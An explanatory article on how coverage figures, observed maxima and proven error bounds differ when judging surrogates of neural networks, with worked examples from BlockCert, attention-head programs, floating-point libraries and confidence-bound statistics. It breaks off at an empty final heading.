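# Coverage figures and formal error bounds: what a measured fraction of inputs within tolerance proves and what it leaves open

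## Two claims about the same error

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, which training tunes until the outputs suit some task. People can run a trained network without knowing how it gets from input to output, so researchers often build a simpler object that computes nearly the same thing. This can be a short program, a small circuit cut out of the network, or sometimes a smaller network. We call the network, or the part of it under study, the *original* and the simpler object the *surrogate*. A close surrogate can serve as an explanation of the original, and engineers can use it to analyse a system that is too complicated to study directly.

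The claim that a surrogate is close to the original usually rests on two numbers. *Coverage* is the fraction of inputs on which the two differ by no more than an accepted amount. A *global error bound* is a number that the difference never exceeds on any input. Both concern the same error, and papers often report them together, but a high coverage figure puts no limit on the worst error because it doesn't limit the error on the remaining inputs.

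### A program in place of an attention head

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the head computes weights that determine how much it draws on every other token. For a text of n tokens, these weights form an n × n table called the attention matrix.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for short Python programs that could reproduce the behavior of attention heads. They recorded each head's attention matrices on a sample of simple stories, gave a summary of them to a language model, and asked for a program that would produce the same matrix from the text alone. They scored each program by the overlap between its matrices and the head's, which is the sum of the smaller of each pair of entries divided by the sum of the larger.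 The score ranges from zero for matrices with no weight in common to 100 percent for identical ones. For GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, the best program for each head reached a mean overlap of 69 percent. The programs also worked to some extent inside the models. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average.

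One minus the overlap is a natural error for such a program. A mean overlap of 69 percent is then neither a coverage figure nor an error bound. One program could reach that mean by overlapping 69 percent on every text, and another by reproducing the matrix perfectly on 69 percent of texts and missing it entirely on the rest. At an accepted error of 0.35, the first program has 100 percent coverage and a worst error of 0.31, while the second has 69 percent coverage and a worst error of 1.

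Agreement on one input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a circuit with only ten connections whose output happens to match the full model's on one input, though the two functions may differ widely on every other input.

### Error, domain, coverage and bound

Write f for the original and g for the surrogate. The *error* on input x is the distance between their outputs:

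e(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a difference. Different norms can give different numbers for the same error, so an error figure is incomplete without its norm. If two outputs are lists of 10,000 numbers that differ by 0.01 in every place, the L∞ norm of their difference (the largest single difference) is 0.01, while the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) is 1.

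The *domain* X is the set of inputs that an "all inputs" claim covers. A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) uses the word in much the same way, for a region, defined by meaningful criteria, of all the data points that could in theory be inputs. For a program that imitates an attention head, the domain might be every text of up to 100 tokens, or only simple stories in English.

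A distribution D over the domain specifies how often each input occurs, which the domain alone does not. In one of the draft standard's examples, developers build a German speech recogniser for equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80 percent of the actual speakers are male. Every speaker still belongs to the domain, yet the observed performance can change. As an invented example, if a surrogate for the recogniser is accurate enough on 99 percent of male voices and 90 percent of female ones, the same surrogate has 94.5 percent coverage under the planned mix and 97.2 percent under the actual one.

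The accepted error is the *tolerance* τ. Coverage at τ is the probability that an input drawn from D has an error within it:

C(τ) = P[e(x) ≤ τ]

Coverage never falls as the tolerance τ grows, so a coverage figure means little without its τ and D. *Empirical coverage* is the same fraction counted over a finite set of tested inputs.

The true worst error is ε* = sup e(x) over the domain, where "sup" (supremum) means the smallest number that no error exceeds. On a finite domain, it is the largest error. Usually nobody knows ε* exactly. A global error bound ε is a number proved to be at least as large as ε*. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for neural networks that approximate the equations of a physical system. A network is a valid approximation with bound ε if, for all x in the domain, the L∞ distance between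 its output and the true one is at most ε.

### "Most inputs" and "every input"

If a proof shows that e(x) ≤ ε for every x in the domain, then C(ε) = 100 percent for any distribution D on the domain, because no input has a larger error. The converse requires 100 percent coverage at τ under *every* distribution on the domain. In that case ε* is at most τ, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst input.

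Full coverage under one distribution D is weaker than an error bound, since D may give no weight to the inputs whose error exceeds the tolerance. Coverage of exactly 100 percent does imply a bound when the domain is finite and D gives every input some weight, but coverage that only rounds to 100 percent does not.

A sample proves even less. If a tester tries 1,000 inputs and the error is within τ on all of them, empirical coverage is 100 percent. The largest error in the sample, the *observed maximum error*, is a lower bound on the true worst error ε*, but the tests don't establish an upper bound.

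If the claim "every input has an error of at most ε" is false, some input has a larger error, and that input is a *counterexample*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks, search for a counterexample and prove the property by establishing that none exists. A test also looks for a counterexample, but only among the inputs it tries. Mathiesen and colleagues use both searches in turn. They train the network to keep the average and largest errors small on sampled inputs, and use the largest error seen in training to suggest a value for ε. An exhaustive search must then confirm that value before it counts as a bound.

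Both a coverage figure and a proven error bound are available for a routine that computes the inverse of the involute function, tan a − a, which describes the shape of gear teeth. *The involute function and its inverse in IEEE 754 double precision* (2026) examines routines for the function and its inverse. Here the exact mathematical function is the original and the routine is the surrogate. Error is measured in ulps, where one ulp is the gap between one representable number and the next. On 50,000 test points, the inverse routine's largest error was 0.5555 ulp. Fifty points had errors of 0.5 ulp or more, so the empirical coverage for errors below 0.5 ulp was 99.9 percent. The paper also proves a bound of 0.6 ulp for every input from 10⁻²⁰⁰ up to 2. The true worst error on that range therefore lies between 0.5555 and 0.6 ulp.

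The lower figure depends on which points are tested, unlike the proved bound of 0.6 ulp. On 44,232 points from an earlier test set, the maximum was 0.5226 ulp. An earlier draft reported 0.5316 ulp from a sample of the same size, whose exact points varied with the machine that generated them. Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ the proof does not apply, and the largest error measured there, 0.4982 ulp, comes from only 171 tested values.

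A proved error bound ε also lets Mathiesen and colleagues treat the original system as the surrogate plus a disturbance of size at most ε. Anything an engineer proves about the surrogate under every such disturbance then holds for the original too, as long as the system stays in the domain. Coverage doesn't support this reasoning, because if the error exceeds ε on even a few inputs, a trajectory may reach one of them, and the argument fails from that point on.

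### One fault among 65,536 inputs

For example, if the input is a 16-bit number, the domain has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 members. A surrogate could match the original exactly on all but one of them and have an error of 1,000 on that one.

Suppose every input is equally likely. Coverage is then 65,535 out of 65,536, or 99.998 percent, even at a tolerance of zero, and the average error is about 0.015. A tester who picks 1,000 different inputs at random has about a 1.5 percent chance (1,000 in 65,536) of including the faulty one. In the other 98.5 percent of runs, the tester would report 100 percent empirical coverage and a maximum observed error of zero. If the sample includes the faulty input, empirical coverage is 99.9 percent, which is lower than the true figure. The tester needs about 62,000 different inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding the fault, and checking all 65,536 is certain to find it.

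Coverage and the chance of detection would be the same if the error were a billion instead of 1,000, but they change with the input distribution. If the surrounding system sends the faulty input half the time, coverage drops to about 50 percent, and if it never sends that input, coverage is 100 percent. The worst error over the domain is 1,000 in both cases.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed an exception in the same essay: when a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Some functions inside neural networks have few enough inputs to test this way. Activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values, often run in 16-bit arithmetic, where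 each has at most 65,536 inputs. For the activation function GELU, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) lists a maximum error of 2 ulp in 16-bit arithmetic and 9 ulp in 32-bit arithmetic, on inputs from 0 to 8.

Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, measured the errors of standard software libraries for functions such as sine and logarithm. Single precision has 2³² − 2²⁴ finite values, about 4.3 billion, and they checked every one for each function of a single input. Double precision has nearly 2⁶⁴ values, too many for them to check, so they searched for large errors instead. An entry of 2.17 in their tables for a one-input function in single precision therefore means that no input has an error above 2.17 ulp, while in double precision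 it means that the largest known error rounds up to 2.17, and another input may have a larger one.

### What someone claims, and what supports it

Two questions separate these cases. The first is whether the claim covers a fraction of the inputs or all of them. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, has the same division. Most of it deals with the worst case, but *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys a field that studies what proportion of all possible alterations leave the network's answer correct.

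The other question is whether the number was measured on a sample, derived from a sample with a stated level of confidence, or proved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks methods of checking AI systems on a similar scale, from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) through ad-hoc testing (level 1) to a formal proof short enough for people to read and check (level 10). That scale combines the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence, and the table below separates them.

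| Support | Claim about a fraction of inputs | Claim about all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on a sample | Empirical coverage. It describes the tested inputs. | Observed maximum error. It is a floor under ε* and can refute a claimed bound but not establish one. Example: the double-precision figures of Gladman and colleagues. |
| Bounded with stated confidence | Lower confidence bound on coverage. It holds for the distribution that supplied the sample. | Sampling alone is seldom enough. The claim needs a small finite domain or an assumption about how fast the error can change. |
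| Proved | Proved coverage of at least η under a stated distribution. Example: Wang and Tsiotras. | Global error bound ε. Examples: Mathiesen and colleagues, and the exhaustive single-precision checks of Gladman and colleagues. |

One paper can occupy several cells. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) makes copies of a transformer's blocks and records each copy's coverage and largest error on a set of prompts. Both numbers belong in the top row. The paper also contains a theorem, verified by the proof checker Lean, that assumes an error bound for all inputs, which belongs in the bottom right cell. Andric uses the letter ε for both the measured maximum and the proved bound, and states that the measured one is not a universal bound.

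Moving down the right-hand column can change which surrogates pass. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits accepted on sampled inputs with circuits of comparable size certified over a whole region of inputs. The certified circuits held up throughout the region, while the others often failed somewhere in it.

Readers most often overlook the bottom left cell. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, use proof to determine whether a network's output is positive with probability at least η when its inputs follow a given distribution. If that output is τ − e(x), they are testing a coverage claim, that the error lies below τ on at least a fraction η of inputs. They prove their method *sound*, meaning that any statement it declares true is true. Sampling could address the same question, but only with a stated confidence.

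A proof of either kind depends on its assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". These include the input domain for a global error bound, and both the domain and the input distribution for a proved fraction. If the inputs follow a different distribution, the proof of the fraction no longer applies.

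Checking every input of the 65,536-input surrogate fills both cells of the bottom row. The check proves a global error bound of 1,000 and, when all inputs are equally likely, coverage of 99.998 percent at zero tolerance. The bound is tight, but reported alone it would suggest that the surrogate is wrong everywhere, while the coverage figure alone would leave out the error of 1,000.

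## How a coverage figure is measured

BlockCert, Andric's system for copying and checking a transformer's blocks, is an example of how raw measurements become a coverage figure. A transformer passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, computes an update, adds it to the vector, and passes the result to the next block. BlockCert pairs each block with its own surrogate and compares the vectors the two produce. Andric applied it to GPT-2 small and two larger models, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat (22 blocks) and Llama-3.2-3B.

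### Tracing and replaying a block

BlockCert first runs the original model on a set of prompts and records what enters and leaves each block. This record is the trace. It then builds the surrogate by writing the block's weights, attention masks and position tables into files, which a short Python program applies in a fixed order. Finally, it feeds the recorded inputs to the surrogate and compares the results with the recorded outputs. For token t of prompt p, the error at block ℓ is

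e_ℓ(p, t) = ‖x̂_t − x_t‖₂

where x_t is the vector that the original block produced, x̂_t is the surrogate's version, and the norm is Euclidean. The largest of these errors over all traced tokens is the observed maximum ε_ℓ, and their average is the mean error.

Each surrogate in these experiments has the same architecture as its block and a direct copy of the block's weights, with no fitting or pruning, so it is no simpler than the original. The errors therefore come only from numerical differences between two programs that carry out the same calculation. High coverage here is evidence that the Python program runs transformer blocks correctly, but not that a short description can replace a block, which is what Hayes and colleagues tested with their programs for attention heads.

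Every surrogate also receives the original's recorded input, so an error in one block can't affect the test of the next. To see the combined effect, Andric stitched the copied blocks into TinyLlama and ran the whole model. The mean difference between the stitched and original vectors was about 0.38 per layer, and the largest was about 2.13, far above the errors of single blocks in the table below. The model's predictions hardly changed, and perplexity was 253.1618 for both versions, differing by about 0.00006.

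### Three kinds of coverage

*Activation coverage* is the fraction of traced tokens whose error is within a threshold:

cov_act(ℓ) = (number of tokens with e_ℓ(p, t) ≤ τ_act) / (number of tokens)

Andric gives 0.01 as an example of τ_act. This is empirical coverage with the token as the unit.

*Path coverage* is the fraction of tokens for which the surrogate matches the original on every discrete decision, such as which earlier tokens the attention mask lets a token attend to and which branch of the code runs.

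*Loss coverage* concerns the model's predictions. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. BlockCert replaces one block with its surrogate, leaves the rest of the model alone, and records how much each token's loss changes. Writing L(p, t) for the original loss and Δ(p, t) for the size of the change,

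cov_loss(ℓ) = Σ L(p, t) · 1[Δ(p, t) ≤ τ_loss] / Σ L(p, t)

The factor 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the example value of τ_loss is 0.001.

This formula weights each token by its original loss, so tokens that the model predicted well count for very little. Suppose nine tokens have a loss of 4 and a tenth has a loss of 0.01. If the surrogate leaves the first nine losses unchanged but raises the tenth to 10, loss coverage is still 36/36.01, or 99.97 percent, even though the surrogate fails on one token in ten.

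A block counts as certified when its activation coverage is at least 0.94 and its loss coverage is at least 0.9, the values Andric typically uses for the larger models. The rule does not use path coverage or the observed maximum. A certified block can therefore have errors of any size on up to 6 percent of the tokens, as long as the effect on loss stays small enough.

### What BlockCert measured

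The default TinyLlama test set has four English prompts about extraction, audits, verifiers and causal masks. They are 23, 21, 24 and 22 tokens long, 90 in all. The ten "stress" prompts are more varied and include legal contracts, poetry, code, translation and safety-related text. They are 22 to 36 tokens long, 251 in all.

In the sweep over all 22 blocks, activation coverage was about 1.0 for blocks 0, 1, 12 to 14, 16, 17 and 21, and about 0.955 for most of the others. The lowest value was about 0.945, at block 15. Andric also compared the two prompt sets on selected blocks. The last column of this table lists the "worst-case" error Andric reports for the stress prompts.

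| Block | Mean error, default prompts | Mean error, stress prompts | Coverage, default prompts | Coverage, stress prompts | Listed worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00169 | 0.00176 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.00657 | 0.00607 | 0.955 | 0.950 | 0.0066 |
| 15 | 0.0266 | 0.0238 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.024 |

Andric traced the dip at block 15 to a few tokens in one prompt. That prompt contained a cluster of safety-related phrases and had a coverage of about 0.91. The tokens had relatively large key and value vectors, which attention compares and mixes. Larger numbers produce larger rounding errors, so this fits a purely numerical cause. Loss coverage stayed at 1.0 on every stress prompt, and Andric concludes that the errors had little effect on the predictions.

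The account of this dip attributes the 0.945 to the stress prompts, but the comparison in the table attributes it to the default prompts. The prompt lengths make the default set more likely. If five of its 90 tokens failed, two in the 23-token prompt and one in each of the others, the average coverage per prompt would be 0.945 and the lowest 0.913. With one failure fewer, the average would be 0.955, so the dip at block 15 may come from a single token. With a sixth failure, coverage would fall to about 0.93 and the block would lose its certificate.

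There is less evidence for the other two models. For GPT-2 small, Andric reports a mean error of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ on two prompts and a coverage that differs from 1 only in the thirteenth decimal place. One failing token in two prompts would lower coverage far more, so the difference must come from rounding in the coverage calculation. For Llama-3.2-3B, Andric extracted blocks 0, 5 and 10, and all three met the same thresholds.

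### What the certificate checks

For every block, BlockCert writes a JSON certificate containing the model's name, the block number, a description of the prompts, the thresholds, the measured errors and coverage figures, and whether the block passes. It also includes a SHA-256 hash of each data file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does.

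A separate program checks the certificate. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that the files are the ones the certificate describes. It then reruns the measurement, compares the results with the recorded values while allowing small numerical differences, and confirms that the verdict follows from the measurements and the thresholds. Someone who doubts the reported figures can repeat the measurement with little computing time. On a laptop, extracting five TinyLlama blocks on the stress prompts took about 30 seconds.

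The idea comes from *proof-carrying code*, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. BlockCert's certificate is a replay certificate, which contains no such proof but establishes that the same files and prompts give the same numbers again. It can expose an altered file or a misreported figure, but not a poor choice of prompts, because the check uses the same prompts.

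Andric calls the resulting guarantee "empirical local soundness". It is empirical because it comes from a finite trace, and local because it concerns one block at a time. It is not formal soundness, because a result measured on 90 or 251 tokens does not guarantee anything about other text.

### What coverage and the mean reveal about the maximum

Coverage and the mean error together force the maximum to be at least a certain size. Let c be the coverage at tolerance τ, m the mean error and M the largest error. The covered tokens have errors of at most τ, so they contribute at most cτ to the mean. The others have errors of at most M and contribute at most (1 − c)M. Therefore

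m ≤ cτ + (1 − c)M

and, whenever c is below 1,

M ≥ (m − cτ) / (1 − c)

The argument also works if the averages weight prompts equally instead of tokens, provided m and c use the same weights.

For block 15 on the stress prompts, the mean error m is 0.0238 and the coverage c is 0.955. With τ = 0.01, the largest error must be at least (0.0238 − 0.00955) / 0.045, or about 0.32. The default prompts give almost the same minimum, 0.31. But the listed worst-case error for this block is 0.024, about 13 times smaller than this minimum allows.

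The floor of 0.32 assumes that every covered token has an error of exactly 0.01. If the covered tokens were perfect, the failing ones would account for the whole mean, and the largest error would be at least 0.53. If all 251 tested tokens count equally in the mean, their errors add up to about 6, so no single error can be larger than that.

The threshold is the least certain part of this calculation, because Andric gives 0.01 only as an example. Each run's actual threshold is in its certificate. At a threshold of 0.02, the floor would fall to about 0.10, still four times the listed figure. A maximum of 0.024 is possible only if the threshold is at least about 0.0238 and nearly every token has almost the same error.

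A simpler explanation is that some entries in the worst-case column are really means. Block 15's entry equals its mean error on the stress prompts after rounding, and block 5's equals its mean error on the default prompts. Block 5's entry of 0.0066 also conflicts with its coverage figure, since coverage below 1 at a threshold of 0.01 means that at least one error exceeds 0.01. Mislabeling doesn't explain every entry, because block 0's listed maximum is above both of its means.

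The replay check wouldn't necessarily catch such a mistake. If the checking program, like the original, calculated a mean and labeled it a maximum, the two numbers would agree. The mistake would matter beyond the table because Andric also enters the measured errors into the composition theorem.

### Tokens, prompts and blocks

The coverage of 0.955 on the four default prompts could come from one failing token in each prompt. The four coverage figures would then be 22/23, 20/21, 23/24 and 21/22, which average 0.955. Coverage measured as the fraction of prompts with no failures would be zero. This pattern is inferred from the prompt lengths, and other patterns fit too. If all four failures were in the 22-token prompt, the average would still be 0.955, but three of the four prompts would be fully covered.

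The highest published coverage for block 5 on any of the ten stress prompts was 0.9722, or 35 of 36 tokens. Every prompt therefore contained at least one failing token, which makes block 5's coverage 0 percent by prompt, although it was 95 percent by token.

The right unit depends on the claim. Counting tokens is reasonable when studying how a block transforms individual vectors. Testing whether the surrogate handles a request correctly requires counting whole prompts, because attention lets a faulty vector at one token affect later tokens. The gap between per-token and per-prompt coverage grows with text length. If each token had an independent 4.5 percent chance of failing, about 32 percent of 25-token prompts would have no failures, and almost no 1,000-token document would.

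Separate coverage figures for each block also don't determine what fraction of tokens is within tolerance at every block. In the full sweep, 14 of TinyLlama's 22 blocks had coverage below 1, each missing roughly four of the 90 tokens. About 95 percent of tokens would be within tolerance at every block if these 14 blocks all missed the same tokens, but fewer than 40 percent would be if they all missed different ones. The traces contain the data needed to count the tokens that pass at every block.

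### What the error itself can miss

All of these figures depend on the chosen error. An error that compares outputs doesn't show whether the surrogate works the way the original does. A BlockCert surrogate does work the same way, because it is built to perform the same operations with the same weights. For a simpler surrogate this is a separate claim, which can be tested using the framework of *causal abstraction*. A researcher changes a value inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the surrogate, and compares the effects. Each error is then measured for a particular input and intervention, so the domain has to specify both.

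*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines one distance between causal models as the largest difference over all inputs and allowed interventions, which corresponds to the true worst error ε*. It also defines the average difference over inputs and the probability that the difference reaches a threshold, which is in effect one minus coverage. Each of these two measures uses the intervention that makes it largest.

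Beckers and colleagues also argue against always using the worst case, because simplified descriptions are often meant to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F ignores the possibility that one corner is superheated and the rest frozen, even if the average is still 70°F. Beckers and colleagues propose weighting the detailed interventions by their likelihood. This makes the simple description usable, but the resulting figure depends on the weights, just as coverage depends on the input distribution.

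A worst-case error of zero can also be uninformative. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives the example of a surrogate with only one possible state. Its consistency error is zero because it can never be in the wrong state, but it carries no information about the original.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on systems whose correct explanations they already knew, including simulated gases and a microprocessor. They average the error over sampled interventions because an average is easier to estimate than a worst case. To find out what the average misses, they built small transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the smallest token came first. This happens with probability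 1/ℓ in a sequence of ℓ tokens, and they calculated that detecting the error 95 percent of the time would take about 2.5ℓ interventions. The measured numbers followed the same linear trend, so the number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was and not on the size of the network.

Many studies of neural networks instead report *interchange intervention accuracy*, a form of coverage. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the internal values thought to hold some variable with those from a second input, and checks whether the output matches what the proposed algorithm would give after the same swap. The score is the fraction of swaps that succeed. Méloux and colleagues note that even a perfect score doesn't certify the explanation, because the test examines only outputs and intermediate steps may still disagree. In their six controlled experiments with deliberately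 invalid explanations, this score detected two, while their own measure, which also disturbs the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, detected all six.

The score also depends on how the researcher locates a variable inside the network. An *alignment map* is a function, usually learned, that translates the network's internal values into a form where each of the algorithm's variables has its own place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task and meets four other conditions. The network must have enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps, the set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different internal states at every layer, and every layer must be able to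 lead to every output.

In one set of experiments, language models had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. With flexible alignment maps, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent even on models with random, untrained weights. Those models had learned nothing about the task, so the score reflected what the map could do. A coverage figure computed from that score would still be perfect.

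Tests on new data can expose part of the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map did not generalize and its accuracy was low. Restricting the map to linear functions is another safeguard. In their experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the network's own performance more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this restriction, noting that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in non-linear form.

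Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's internal space, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes it look as though the network uses that property. They trained such a map on Llama-3.1-8B for the "carry" in two-digit addition, and interventions through it changed the tens digit as the proposed algorithm predicted. But removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions to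 add.

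## From tested inputs to a whole distribution

A surrogate that passes 1,000 tests out of 1,000 has an empirical coverage of 100 percent, but its true coverage may be lower. A *lower confidence bound* is an estimated minimum for the true coverage, calculated from the sample by a method that sets it too high for at most a stated share of samples. At 95 percent confidence, that share is one in 20.

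The usual calculation requires the tester to draw the inputs independently from a declared distribution, to settle the tolerance and the number of tests before seeing any results, and not to report the best of several results. Breaking any of these conditions can make the bound too high, though each fault can be corrected.

### The exact binomial bound

Under these conditions, every test passes with the same probability, the true coverage c, and the number of passes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of at least k passes in n tests is

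P[at least k passes] = Σ (n choose j) · c^j · (1 − c)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of c that makes this probability 0.05. If the true coverage were any lower, at least this many passes would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

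If all n tests pass, the equation becomes cⁿ = 0.05, so the coverage is at least 0.05^(1/n) and the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 1,000 passes, the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent. In the earlier example of one fault among 65,536 inputs, a tester whose 1,000 draws missed the fault could correctly claim a coverage of at least 99.7 percent, even though the faulty input would still have an error of 1,000.

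Failures raise the number of tests that a claim needs. The table gives the smallest sample that supports each coverage at 95 percent confidence.

| Coverage to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A coverage of 0.955 on BlockCert's 90 default tokens means that 86 passed and four failed. Even if the tokens were independent tests, the lower bound on coverage over the whole distribution would be only 0.901. The block therefore meets the 0.94 threshold on the trace, but this result doesn't show that it meets the threshold on the distribution.

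Many evaluations instead use a normal approximation, whose 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured fraction. If every test passes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100 percent, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulated evaluations with 100 questions and known true success rates, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

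Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation, to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But a claim about minimum coverage can need the extra width. After ten passes in ten tests, the one-sided lower bound is 78.7 percent with Wilson and 74.1 percent with Clopper–Pearson. If the true coverage were 78 percent, ten passes would occur 8.3 percent of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too high more often than the stated 5 percent.

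A Bayesian calculation gives a probability for the coverage itself, but it needs a starting assumption. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, assume that every coverage value is equally likely before testing. After n passes and no failures, the probability that the coverage is at least ω is then 1 − ω^(n+1). This assumption has the same effect as one extra pass, so at the 95 percent level, ten passes in ten tests support a coverage of at least 76 percent instead of 74.

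### Ten prompts are not 251 tests

The 251 tokens in BlockCert's stress set come from only ten prompts. Tokens in the same prompt share a subject and a style, and attention links them, so their errors can occur together, as they did in block 15.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for such groups, the *clustered standard error*, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. If every prompt has m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tokens in the same prompt, then n tokens are worth about

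n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten prompts of 25 tokens each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 250 tokens to the equivalent of 74, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 19. If all tokens in a prompt pass or fail together, only ten observations remain.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, instead repeatedly resamples whole groups from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies. Neither method helps when every token passes, because the estimated variation is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that missed the true value too often when there were few groups.

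The safer fix is to count prompts instead of tokens. Blocks 0 and 10 of TinyLlama had an activation coverage of 1.0 on the stress set. Treating the 251 tokens as independent would support a lower bound of 98.8 percent on coverage, but ten out of ten prompts passing supports only 74 percent. The four default prompts support only 47 percent. These bounds also apply to the average share of tokens that pass per prompt, because that average can't be lower than the share of prompts in which every token passes. Supporting a bound of 95 percent takes 59 prompts, all passing, whatever their length.

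Even the 74 percent assumes that the ten prompts were drawn at random from a larger collection. Andric designed them by hand to be varied and difficult, which is a sensible way to look for problems, but it means the percentage doesn't apply to any distribution. A tester who wants a confidence bound has to choose a collection first, such as a body of text or a log of user requests, and sample from it at random. The bound then applies only to that collection.

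### The observed maximum is a coverage statement

The largest error in a sample supports a claim about coverage, which the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941, but people often report that error as though it described the worst case.

Let q be the error level that 95 percent of inputs stay within. The largest of n independently drawn errors can be below q only if every draw comes from that 95 percent, which happens with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 this is 4.8 percent. With 95 percent confidence, therefore, the maximum of 59 draws is at least as large as the error on 95 percent of inputs. In general, n draws support a coverage of γ with confidence

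β = 1 − γⁿ

The tester needs 299 draws to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of inputs are within tolerance. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) lists 459 draws for the same fraction at 99 percent confidence.

If the largest error in n draws is M, the formula gives 95 percent confidence that at least 0.05^(1/n) of inputs have an error of at most M. This equals the zero-failure bound, even though the tester set the tolerance to M only after seeing the data. With 59 draws, the guaranteed fraction is about 95 percent, and the errors on the remaining inputs, up to 5 percent of the total, can be any size.

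Nuclear engineers rely heavily on this result. Germany's nuclear safety institute, GRS, introduced it to the field around 1990. Analysts run a computer model of a reactor repeatedly with randomly varied parameters and compare the largest output with a safety limit. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulations.

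An observed maximum can vary widely when the whole procedure is repeated. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) shows that a second maximum has an even chance of being larger than the first. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. The maxima ranged from 22 to 132. The distribution's true 95th percentile is about 27.7, and 940 of the maxima exceeded it, close to the expected 952. The smallest maximum covered only about 88 percent of the distribution, and the largest covered nearly all of it. With any of these samples, an analyst would have reported the maximum as a bound on 95 percent of outputs with 95 percent confidence.

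A single sample also supports many coverage statements. The maximum of 59 draws covers 95 percent of inputs with 95 percent confidence and 98 percent of inputs with 70 percent confidence.

A larger sample lets the tester discard some of the largest errors. With 93 draws, the second-largest error covers 95 percent of inputs at 95 percent confidence, provided the tester chose that rank before seeing the errors. Since ranks are whole numbers, the confidence seldom equals the target exactly. With 100 draws, the second-largest error gives 96.3 percent confidence, while the third-largest gives less than 95 percent. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) names this mismatch as the method's main limitation, because the resulting limits are often more extreme than necessary.

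Pál and Makai recommend the sign test, which fixes the safety limit first and then counts how many runs stay below it. For a surrogate, this is empirical coverage at a tolerance chosen in advance, with a confidence bound. Repeated samples still give different counts, but the tolerance stays fixed, so two testers can compare their results directly.

### Every tolerance at once

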